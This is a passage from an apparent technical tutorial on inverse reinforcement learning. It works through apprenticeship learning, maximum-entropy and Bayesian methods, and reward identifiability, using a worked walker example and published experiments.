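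Any other starting policy would have given the same wrong sign. Cut-push has more progress and more hazard than either of the other routes, so the direction from any other policy to the walker's is positive in both features. The weights depend on the starting policy as well as on the walker. In the rain, they would lead an imitator through the deep mud, as the weights (1, 0) did.

The weights can look even stranger when the expert mixes routes. The softmax walker with β = 1 has feature expectations of (1.41, 0.75). Starting from the long way, the algorithm first adds cut-push, and the best mixture of these two routes is still 0.08 from the walker's feature expectations. The next weights point along (−0.83, 0.55). The algorithm then adds the missing route, cut-stop, because it is the best route under these weights, though as preferences they would describe a walker who dislikes progress and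 enjoys hazard. The max-margin version can now mix all three routes in exactly the walker's proportions, while the projection version is still 0.06 away after the same step.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems about both versions, for k features with values between 0 and 1. The first says that the algorithm stops after at most

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) )

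rounds. To see why it makes steady progress, take the projection version. The new policy is the best one for w = μ_E − μ̄, so it goes at least as far in the direction w as the expert does. Moving towards it must therefore bring μ̄ closer to μ_E. As long as the distance is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most

√( k/(k + (1−γ)²ε²) )

Since the distance is at most √k/(1−γ) to begin with, counting the multiplications needed to reach ε gives the theorem.

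The second theorem allows for errors in the estimate of μ_E. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator comes within ε of the expert's return if the number of demonstrated trajectories satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of m bounded numbers is far from its expected value. It applies the inequality to each feature, adds the probabilities of a large error across all k features, and allows ε/2 for the sampling error and ε/2 for the distance at which the algorithm stops.

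With k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, returns can't exceed 10, so ε is a tenth of the maximum. The first factor is 20/0.1² = 2,000 and the logarithm of 400 is 5.99, which gives about 12,000 trajectories. Based on the shrinking factor above, the algorithm may need up to about 33,000 rounds to reach the required distance of 0.5, and it solves a forward problem in each round. These are worst-case figures, and both experiments needed far less.

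### The gridworld and the five driving styles

The first experiment used the 128 by 128 grid. Each of the 64 regions had a one in ten chance of containing a reward, and 30% of attempted moves went in a random direction. The projection version converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simpler imitators. One copied the expert's action in any state the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region. One always took the expert's most frequent action there, and the other chose among the four actions as often as the expert had. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the first imitator needed. The regional rules were too crude to reach that level with any number of trajectories. For 64 features and an error of a tenth of the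 maximum return, the theorem's guarantee requires about 100,000 trajectories. The comparison slightly overstates the algorithm's performance, because it used whichever policy on the algorithm's list did best under the true reward, which a real user would not know.

The second experiment used the driving simulator, with one two-minute demonstration for each of the five styles. Besides the "nice" driver, there was a "nasty" one who hit as many cars as possible. Two kept to the right-hand side, one leaving the road to avoid cars and the other returning to it to hit them. The last stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds for each style and chose a policy from the list by inspection. They had not specified a true reward, so they could not score the policies against one.

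| Style | Feature | Driver | Learned policy | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty | collision | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Nasty | off the road, left | 0 | 0 | −0.110 |
| Nasty | off the road, right | 0 | 0 | −0.006 |
| Middle lane | collision | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Middle lane | left lane | 0 | 0 | −0.277 |
| Middle lane | middle lane | 1 | 1 | 0.813 |
| Middle lane | right lane | 0 | 0 | −0.510 |

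The feature expectations in the two middle columns, which are roughly shares of driving time, match well, but some weights are hard to interpret as preferences. The right lane's weight is almost twice as negative as the left lane's for the middle-lane driver, even though that driver had no stated reason to prefer one outer lane to the other. The nasty driver cared about hitting cars, but the penalty for leaving the road is about twenty times as large on the left as on the right. Abbeel and Ng observe that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found".

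### Known signs and a game against the worst weights

An imitator who matches a bad expert will be equally bad. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) avoids this by using the sign of each weight, which the analyst often knows already. The analyst defines every feature so that more of it is better. The true weights are then non-negative, and the analyst can scale them to sum to 1.

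They set the problem up as a game between two players. An apprentice chooses a mixture of policies with feature expectations μ, and an opponent who has seen the choice picks the admissible weights that are worst for the apprentice. The apprentice wants to maximise

min_w [w·μ − w·μ_E]

which is the smallest possible advantage over the expert. The best achievable value, v∗, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the opponent had to choose the weights first, and the apprentice could then answer with an optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert.

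For the walker, we replace hazard with safety, defined as minus the hazard, so the true weights become (0.7, 0.3). Suppose a careless walker always takes the short cut and then stops in the mud, with one unit of progress and half a unit of hazard. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would match these feature values, giving a return of 0.55 under the true weights. The apprentice in the game does better by taking cut-push 20% of the time and the long way 80% of the time. It averages 1.2 units of progress and 0.3 of hazard, which improves both features by 0.2. Its advantage over the careless walker is therefore 0.2 for all admissible weights, including the true ones, under which its return is 0.75.

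The apprentice can't do better than an optimal walker, so v∗ = 0 and the apprentice copies cut-push. The opponent's best weights, written in terms of hazard again, can be anything from (0.6, −0.4) to (1, 0). Knowing the signs rules out a liking for hazard but doesn't determine how much the walker dislikes it, if at all.

Syed and Schapire find the apprentice's mixture with a multiplicative-weights algorithm. It starts with equal weights on all features and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight away from the features on which this policy did well relative to the expert and towards those on which it did badly, and repeats. The final mixture gives every round's policy the same probability. Each round takes about as much computation as one of Abbeel and Ng's, but the number of rounds grows only with log k.

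With no other sources of error, the guarantee for the ten-feature example requires about 9,300 rounds instead of 33,000, and about 10,800 trajectories instead of 12,000. With 64 features at the same precision, it requires about 14,000 trajectories instead of 100,000. Fewer trajectories are needed because the sampling error is analyzed more tightly, and Syed and Schapire believe this analysis also applies to the projection algorithm.

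They tested the game-based method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast, was indifferent to collisions and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that rate, while the apprentice from the game-based method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection algorithm copied this behavior, but the game-based apprentice drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

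The second result depends on an assumption that the demonstration contradicts. A driver who tries to hit cars presumably wants to, so the apprentice did better only by the researchers' standards, not the driver's. Syed and Schapire advise an analyst who is unsure of the sign of a feature's weight to include both the feature and its negative. If every feature is paired this way, any departure from the expert makes some feature worse, so v∗ is zero and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert.

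The method also works without an expert if μ_E is set to zero. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case return, which for the walker's problem is the long way, because it involves no hazard. In the simulator, the resulting policy drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road.

### Reading the weights off a classifier

The algorithms that learn from trajectories have to solve a forward problem in every round, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Klein and colleagues avoid this with SCIRL (structured classification-based inverse reinforcement learning). It estimates ψ(s,a) under the expert's policy, then trains a linear classifier that scores each action by w·ψ(s,a) and predicts the highest-scoring one. Since this score is the expert's action value, the classifier's coefficients are also reward weights. SCIRL has to evaluate only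 the expert's policy, but acting on the learned reward still requires solving one forward problem.

Many linear classifiers would work. Klein and colleagues choose one that applies a penalty whenever the expert's action fails to outscore every alternative by at least 1, plus a small penalty on the length of w. For the optimal walker, the shortest weight vector that meets both margins is (0.5, 0.5). These weights predict every choice correctly but again give hazard the wrong sign.

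The classifier doesn't choose the walker's true weights because they make the choice of route fairly close. Their margins are 0.25 at the start and 0.40 in the mud, so the weights would have to be scaled up to (2.8, −1.2) for both margins to be at least 1. That vector is more than four times as long as (0.5, 0.5), and the classifier favours shorter vectors. However, the walker's behaviour doesn't show that the choice was easy.

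SCIRL's guarantee concerns the learned reward. Let V_w^{π_E} be the value of the expert's policy under the learned weights and V_w∗ the best possible value under them. Then, on average over the states the expert visits,

0 ≤ E[V_w∗ − V_w^{π_E}] ≤ C/(1−γ) · ( ε_Q + 2γ‖R_w‖_∞ ε_c/(1−γ) )

Here ε_c is the share of states in which the classifier predicts the wrong action, ε_Q measures the error in the action values from estimating ψ, and ‖R_w‖_∞ is the largest absolute reward. The constant C is at least 1 and grows if other policies often reach states that the expert rarely visits. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1, an exact ψ and C = 1, a classification error of 1% gives a bound of 1.8, while values can be at most 10.

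If both kinds of error are zero, the expert is optimal under the learned weights. Klein and colleagues conclude that no other policy is optimal, but this conclusion also requires that no rejected action ties with the expert's. Under the weights (0.6, −0.4), for example, the long way ties with the expert's action.

Zero weights also satisfy the bound. Klein and colleagues reply that training is very unlikely to end there, because a classifier with zero weights would have to guess, which gives the worst possible classification error. This answers the objection about the zero reward, but it doesn't bring the other weights in the cone any closer to the true ones.

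SCIRL was tested on a simulated three-lane highway, where the expert optimised a hand-written reward that favoured speed and penalised leaving the road and, most heavily, collisions. The features were 729 indicators, one for each combination of the car's position, the nearest car's position and the speed. After about a hundred observed steps, SCIRL performed as well as the projection algorithm, and both were close to the expert. The projection algorithm ran for 70 rounds with the exact model, and SCIRL was about a hundred times faster. An ordinary classifier did worse with 400 steps than SCIRL did with about ten. Performance here is the return under the expert's reward, which measures imitation, not the accuracy of the weights.

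Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, questioned whether estimating a reward is worthwhile. They proved that an ordinary classifier trained on the expert's states loses at most 2‖R‖_∞ε_c/(1−γ)² under any true reward R. This bound lacks the C and ε_Q that appear in the bound for the learned reward, which suggests that estimating a reward first only adds errors. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because one bound limits the loss under the true reward and the other limits the loss under the learned reward, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss.

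Piot and colleagues compared the classifier with SCIRL on 100 randomly generated decision processes. The classifier did better as the demonstrations grew longer when every state-action pair had its own random reward, but SCIRL did better when the reward depended only on the state. They suggest that a reward spread over every pair makes the immediate choice matter most, which suits a classifier, whereas other rewards require planning ahead.

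They then changed the transition probabilities without changing which states could follow each action. With enough data, policies based on the learned rewards did better than an exact copy of the expert's old policy when rewards were sparse or depended only on the state. When every pair had a random reward, the classifier remained better after the change.

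## Fitting weights to a softmax expert

A softmax expert takes better routes more often, so the route frequencies show how much better one route is than another. We can therefore choose the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable, without any rule about margins.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues reached this method from a different starting point in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that an imitator match the expert's feature expectations, but objected that many mixtures of policies satisfy it. To choose among them, they used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, because choosing any other would mean assuming something the facts do not support.

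Let P(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ and φ(τ) its feature total, and suppose for now that the transitions are deterministic. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to two constraints: the average of φ(τ) must equal the expert's, and the probabilities must add up to 1. We attach a vector of multipliers θ to the first constraint and a number ν to the second, then set the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero:

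−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·φ(τ) + ν = 0

P(τ) is therefore proportional to exp(θ·φ(τ)). Writing θ = w/β gives

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)/β) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the numerators over all trajectories. The multipliers are the reward weights divided by the temperature.

With γ = 1 and deterministic transitions, the softmax expert has exactly this distribution. The log-probability of each action is (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β, where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'). When we add these log-probabilities along a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel, leaving (return − V(start))/β. For the walker, Z is 6.33 and log Z is 1.85, which is the entropy-regularised value of the start.

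Now let φ̂ be the average feature total of the demonstrations. Their average log-probability is

L(w) = w·φ̂/β − log Z(w)

and its gradient is

∇L(w) = (φ̂ − E_w[φ(τ)])/β

which is the expert's feature totals minus the model's, up to the factor 1/β. If the expert's routes contain more progress than the model predicts, the weight on progress should rise. L is concave, so a search that climbs the gradient can't get stuck on a lower peak.

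When the likelihood is maximized, the model's feature expectations equal the expert's. By Abbeel and Ng's argument, an imitator who follows the fitted model then earns the expert's expected return, whatever the true weights are. This holds even if the expert is not a softmax expert, but the fitted weights can be interpreted as the expert's preferences only if the softmax model is correct.

### Recovering the walker's weights by hand

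Suppose the walker has β = 1 and the log is long enough to give exact frequencies: 0.408 for cut-push, 0.274 for cut-stop and 0.318 for long-continue. In the ratio of two of these probabilities Z cancels, so the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two returns:

log(0.408/0.274) = w·((2, 1.5) − (1, 0.5)) = w₁ + w₂ = 0.40

log(0.408/0.318) = w·((2, 1.5) − (1, 0)) = w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 0.25

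Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.5w₂ = −0.15, so w₂ = −0.3 and w₁ = 0.7, which are the true weights. The optimal walker's log gave only inequalities for the same two expressions, and these did not determine the sign of the weight on progress.

The calculation does not test the softmax model, because the two weights can be chosen to match any mixture of the three routes in which every route appears. A test would need more routes, so that the weights could not fit every such mixture.

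### The algorithm

In most problems the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon, so nobody can list them to compute the model's feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues used two sweeps through the decision process instead. Written with soft values, the algorithm is:

1. Average the feature totals of the demonstrations to get φ̂, and choose starting weights.
2. Backward pass: begin at the last step, where nothing follows. For each action compute Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + V(s'), then for each state V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/β). Repeat for the step before, until you reach the start.
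3. Set the policy to π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).
4. Forward pass: begin with the probabilities of the starting states. Multiply by the policy and the transitions to find how likely each state-action pair is at each step. Multiply these probabilities by the features and add them up.
5. Move the weights by a small multiple of φ̂ minus the total from step 4, and return to step 2 until the difference is negligible.

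At the walker's true weights, the backward pass gives values of 0.91 for the mud, 0.35 for the road and 1.85 for the start. In the forward pass, the walker enters the mud on 68% of days and takes the road on 32%. The first step contributes features of (0.84, 0.34), pushing on adds (0.41, 0.41) and the road adds (0.16, 0). The total is (1.41, 0.75), which matches the log, so the weights stop changing.

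The weights converge slowly. If the analyst starts from zero weights and adds the full difference each round, the weights after ten rounds are about (0.19, 0.09). The model's feature totals are already within 0.01 of the walker's, but the weight on hazard has the wrong sign. It stays positive for more than twenty rounds, and both weights take roughly 300 rounds to come within 0.01 of their true values. Routes with more progress also tend to have more hazard, so raising one weight and lowering the other hardly changes the predictions. An analyst who stops once the behaviour matches may therefore have misleading weights, even if the model imitates the walker well.

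Some logs, such as one that contains only cut-push, have no best-fitting weights, so the loop would raise the weights forever. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2015) prevents this by shrinking the whole weight vector whenever its largest entry exceeds a limit. The method also uses trajectories from people who may not be experts, by penalising weights that give very different returns to similar trajectories.

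### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Matching the data to a road map gave them about 13,000 trips. They dropped roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

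The researchers modeled the map as a deterministic decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions. Each trip ended at its own destination, but all trips shared one set of weights. The 22 features measured miles driven by road type, speed and number of lanes, and counted turns by type. To save time, they fitted the weights over a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

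They compared the method with three others: predicting the fastest route, maximum margin planning (a relative of the margin methods for optimal experts), and an action-based model. In the action-based model, the driver is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks each turn with probability proportional to exp(Q∗).

| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted | Average log-probability of a trip |
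|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It beat the action-based model by only about a percentage point in distance. The gap in log-probability is more impressive: with natural logarithms, maximum entropy assigns a typical trip almost three times the probability that the action-based model does.

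Nobody knew the drivers' true weights, so the study tested how well the model predicted routes, not whether it recovered the weights. The fitted penalties, expressed in seconds, included 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made of many short roads. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), used the same drivers to predict the next turn, the route and the destination. To predict the destination, the model computes how efficient the journey so far would be for each possible end point, then combines this with how common that end point is.

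Ziebart and colleagues explain the maximum-entropy model's advantage over the action-based model by how each distributes probability among routes. A walker with zero weights finds all three routes equally good, and the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. The action-based model splits probability evenly at the first step and again at the mud, so the long way gets a half and the other two routes get a quarter each. The action-based model therefore gives less probability to routes through places with many options, for reasons unrelated to the reward.

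Maximum entropy has the opposite weakness. If the map lists "push on" twice, once for each side of the same puddle, the true weights predict that the walker takes the short cut 77% of the time instead of 68%, even though the walker's preferences have not changed.

The choice of model affects the weights far more than the predictions. Suppose the analyst fits the action-based model to the softmax walker's log. The choices in the mud again give w₁ + w₂ = 0.40. At the start, the log-odds in favor of the short cut are 0.76, which the action-based model equates to 0.5w₂ + 0.40. The solution is w = (−0.33, 0.73), so the walker appears to dislike progress and enjoy hazard. The model reproduces every frequency in the log exactly, so the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data.

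### A distribution over the weights

A single best-fitting vector doesn't show how many others fit almost as well. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability distribution over rewards instead. As Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the analyst starts with a prior P(w) and applies Bayes' rule:

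P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | w) P(w)

Ramachandran and Amir took the likelihood from the action-based model, but any model of the expert can supply it. For the walker, suppose the analyst considers only the true weights (0.7, −0.3) and the weights (1, 0), gives them equal prior probability and uses the softmax model with β = 1. Under (1, 0), the three routes have probabilities 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Ten days with four cut-push, three cut-stop and three long-continue raise the probability of the true weights only from 50% to 65%. A hundred days split 41, 27 and 32 among the same routes raise it to 99.7%.

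A bell-shaped prior also removes the need for a separate bound on the weights, because it makes very large weights improbable. The posterior therefore has a definite peak even when the log contains only cut-push.

With more than a few features, no one can compute the posterior distribution exactly, so the usual approach is to sample from it with the Metropolis–Hastings method. The program proposes a small random change to w and checks how the change affects the product of prior and likelihood. It always accepts a change that increases the product, and it accepts one that halves the product with probability one half. In the long run, the vectors it visits form a sample from the posterior. The method is slow because each proposal requires solving the forward problem again. Ratia and colleagues instead repeatedly adjust the weights to increase the likelihood until they reach its maximum, without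 estimating the distribution. In their tests on grids and a sailing simulator, this did better than the other methods they tried, including Syed and Schapire's.

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, apply the Bayesian approach to demonstrations from several experts with different weights. They use a Dirichlet process prior, so the number of expert types need not be set in advance. The sampler alternates between assigning each trajectory to a type and updating each type's weights by Metropolis–Hastings. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid with 16 binary features describing the nearest coloured objects, using ten trajectories from an expert drawn to red objects and ten from one drawn to blue. After 500 rounds, the sampler found two types and sorted all twenty trajectories correctly.

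The recovered weights pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones. With every vector scaled to length 1, the average distance from a true vector to the nearest recovered one was 1.355, and two vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart. Katupilla and Lakshminath describe the relevant weights as accurately recovered, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. The poor recovery may be partly because their grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the second expert's preference for blue could never affect its behaviour.

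With a third type of expert, the sampler found the right number of types but assigned many trajectories to the wrong type. Raising the prior's tendency to create new types didn't help. The experts had different weights but often behaved alike, so their trajectories didn't contain enough information to tell them apart.

### Random transitions and causal entropy

When transitions are random, a trajectory depends on chance as well as the expert's choices. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) approximated a trajectory's probability as proportional to exp(w·φ(τ)/β) times the probabilities of its transitions. The backward pass then computes the value of an uncertain next state as β log E[exp(V(s')/β)], whereas a softmax expert uses the average, E[V(s')].

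The approximation overvalues gambles because it treats a lucky outcome partly as something the walker can choose. Suppose the walker can take a ferry that is equally likely to land at a place worth 2 or a place worth 0, or a path certain to be worth 1.2. The ferry's average value is 1, so a softmax expert with β = 1 takes it 45% of the time. The 2008 formula gives the ferry a value of 1.43 and predicts that the expert takes it 56% of the time.

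Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing which entropy to maximise. *Causal entropy* adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment:

H = Σ_t H(a_t | s₁, …, s_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

An ordinary conditional entropy would let each action depend on states that have not happened yet. Maximising the causal entropy instead, with the transition probabilities fixed and the feature expectations matched, gives the softmax expert's recursion. The only change to the five-step algorithm is that the backward pass averages V(s') over the possible next states. The gradient is still the difference between observed and expected features. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that the maximum-causal-entropy policy minimises the worst-case log loss of its predictions over all behaviours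 with the given feature expectations.

One test of the method used a simulated helicopter hovering task. The demonstrations were five 100-step trajectories made by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller that was optimal for the maximum-causal-entropy weights performed at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. As with the taxis, this measures performance, not the accuracy of the weights.

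### Likelihood and the min-max loss

Causal entropy leaves the analyst with two objectives that look the same but can differ. One is the likelihood of the expert's actions. The other is the *min-max loss*

min_w max_π [w·μ(π) + βH(π)] − w·φ̂

Here H(π) is the policy's expected total entropy. The inner maximum is the softmax expert's value at the start, V(s₁), so the loss measures how far the demonstrations fall short of the best achievable under w. The gradient of the loss is the model's feature expectations minus φ̂, and the five-step algorithm is gradient descent on this loss.

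Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove exactly how the two are related. For a softmax expert, β log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')] − V(s). Adding this up along one trajectory from a fixed start gives

−β Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t) = V(s₁) − w·φ(τ) + Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})])

The left side is β times the negative log-likelihood, and V(s₁) − w·φ(τ) is the min-max loss. The last sum adds up how much better or worse each next state turned out than expected. The paper's Theorem 3.1 follows directly. With unlimited data, this sum averages to zero and the two objectives have the same solutions. With deterministic transitions, the sum is always zero, so the objectives also agree on any finite log. On a finite log with random transitions, they generally differ.

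For example, if the ferry lands well on seven of ten crossings, the likelihood depends only on the decisions to board, while minimizing the min-max loss means trying to match the features from the lucky landings, as though the walker had aimed for them.

The min-max loss is always convex in w, because the softmax expert's value V(s₁) is convex and the other term is linear. The negative log-likelihood may not be convex, because it also contains −E[V(s_{t+1})], which is concave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example with two steps and two weights, where the first action leads to either of two states with equal probability and the data is a single trajectory. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at weights (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them. A search that starts on the wrong side of such a ridge may never find the best weights.

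In *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) approach the same connection through duality. They use discounting and weight the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t, so that the values along a trajectory still cancel. Their surrogate objective is the demonstrations' average discounted return minus the expected soft value of the start state, which is the min-max loss with its sign reversed. They prove that for linear rewards, maximising this surrogate is the Lagrangian dual of maximising causal entropy subject to matching features, which makes the surrogate concave. The two problems have the same optimal value, and the reward weights in one are the multipliers in the other, as in the derivation for deterministic transitions.

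Zeng and colleagues consider the surrogate more accurate than the likelihood of a finite log, because the surrogate uses the known transition probabilities instead of the observed transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect the likelihood to need fewer demonstrations when transitions are random, if the expert is a softmax expert. For now, the strongest practical argument for the min-max loss is that we know how to minimise it.

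Solving the forward problem completely before every change in the weights takes a lot of computation. Zeng and colleagues instead alternate one policy improvement with one small step in the weights. The policy adapts faster than the weights change, so it stays close to the forward problem's solution for the current weights. For linear rewards, they prove that the procedure approaches the best-fitting weights.

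### The economists' likelihood

John Rust maximised the same kind of likelihood in 1987. He studied how Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for a bus fleet, decided when to replace the engines. Rust's model includes hidden extreme-value shocks, so Zurcher's choice probabilities are those of a softmax expert. Rust's *nested fixed point* algorithm solves the decision problem for the current parameters in an inner loop, then adjusts the parameters to raise the likelihood in an outer loop. The maximum-entropy algorithm has the same structure, although it came two decades later, from the idea of matching features.

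The warning about random transitions applies to this work too. Zeng and colleagues note that the likelihood for one group of Rust's buses is not concave. Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions about the shocks. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) develops a broader model of drivers' choices that includes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a special case, and uses Bayesian methods to fit it to routes in a large Brazilian city.

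Economists also found a way to avoid the nested loops. In 1993, Hotz and Miller showed that the log-odds of observed choices give differences in value, so an analyst can first estimate the choice probabilities and then work out the rewards. Errors in the estimated probabilities carry over to the rewards.

### One classification and a few regressions

Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, turn this two-stage idea into a general method. They begin with the reward r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s), with β = 1, which always fits the expert's behaviour. Under this reward, every state has a soft value of zero and the softmax policy is the expert's own. For the walker, the rewards are −0.38 for the short cut, −1.15 for the long way, −0.51 for pushing on, −0.91 for stopping and 0 for continuing. They reproduce the walker's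 behaviour perfectly, but they only describe how likely the walker is to take each action, not what the walker prefers.

To get from this reward to the right one, the analyst needs outside information about each state. In the simplest case, each state has an *anchor action* a₀ whose reward g(s) is known. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
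2. Solve Q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) Q(s',a₀) by repeated regression on observed transitions.
3. Set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) + g(s).

The Q in step 2 is the value of always taking the anchor action afterwards, under an artificial reward. Its equation is linear, with no maximum or softmax over later actions, so standard regression tools can solve it. The analyst needs examples of what followed each action, but not the transition probabilities.

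Suppose the analyst knows the rewards of stopping (0), taking the long way (0.35) and continuing on the road (0.35). In the mud, Q is −0.51 for pushing on and −0.91 for stopping, so pushing on has a reward of 0.40. At the start, Q is −0.38 − 0.35 − 0.91 = −1.65 for the short cut (−1.646 before rounding) and −1.15 − 0.35 − 0.35 = −1.85 for the long way. The short cut's Q is 0.20 higher, so its reward is 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55. Both recovered rewards are correct, and with the features they give w = (0.7, −0.3).

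The recovered rewards depend on the anchors. If the analyst assumes that all three known actions have zero reward, the method again gives pushing on a reward of 0.40, but it gives the short cut −0.15. The walker's choices are equally probable under both tables of rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, while the environment and discount stay the same, any reward that fits gives the same differences in value between policies. An analyst who only wants to compare policies can therefore use log π_E as the reward, without anchors. The analyst still needs anchors to interpret the reward or use it under new transitions.

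They also allow constraints other than anchors, such as a known average reward in each state. In simulations with known rewards, they compared their method with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns mainly from occasions when the expert took the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rarely chosen anchor, the mean squared error of the estimated rewards was 0.91 for their method and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while their method's error stayed below 0.5.

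The first step is error-prone when the expert is nearly optimal. If the walker has β = 0.1, cut-stop appears on fewer than 2% of days. A small error in estimating such a low probability causes a large error in its logarithm. Van der Laan and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as the rarest action becomes rarer.

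## When the weights are uniquely determined

The softmax walker's route frequencies gave two equations for two weights, with exactly one solution. Not every problem determines the weights uniquely. To see when a softmax expert's weights are identifiable, suppose the analyst knows β and the transition probabilities and has unlimited data. The analyst then knows the expert's exact policy in every state the expert can reach, so any remaining uncertainty about the weights isn't due to sampling error.

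### What a policy leaves open

We begin with a reward that can be any table of numbers. For a softmax expert, β log π(a|s) is the action value minus V(s), the entropy-regularised value of the state, so

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) V(s')

The analyst knows everything on the right side of the formula except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any choice of V, with one number per state, the formula gives exactly one reward that has those numbers as its values and produces the observed policy. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to recover, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state.

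Now take two rewards, r and r′, that both fit the policy. When we subtract one formula from the other, the log-probabilities cancel. Writing h for the difference between the two sets of values, we get

r′(s,a) − r(s,a) = h(s) − γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) h(s')

This kind of change is called *potential-based shaping*, and h is its potential. It never alters which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because designers often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, and some additions do alter which behaviour is best.

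For the walker, a potential of 0.2 in the mud and zero elsewhere subtracts 0.2 from the reward for entering the mud and adds 0.2 to the reward for either action there. The short cut's reward falls from 0.55 to 0.35, while the reward for pushing on rises to 0.60 and the reward for stopping rises to 0.20. The three routes still return 0.95, 0.55 and 0.70, so the walker behaves as before. The same ambiguity affects the economists' model with hidden shocks, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves equivalent to the softmax model.

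*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only reward changes that preserve optimal policies in every decision process. In a particular process, an optimal expert's policy stays optimal under many other changes, so its choices are consistent with a cone of weights. A softmax expert's choice frequencies also reveal the size of the differences between action values, so if β is known, the reward is determined except for shaping and the rewards in states the expert can't reach.

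### What linearity adds

A linear reward can't include an arbitrary toll. Let u = w′ − w be the difference between two weight vectors, so that their rewards differ by u·φ(s,a). The two vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when some potential h satisfies

u·φ(s,a) = h(s) − γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) h(s')

for every state and action the expert can reach. With a finite horizon, h may also depend on the step, and it is zero once the process ends. The weights are identifiable if u = 0 is the only solution.

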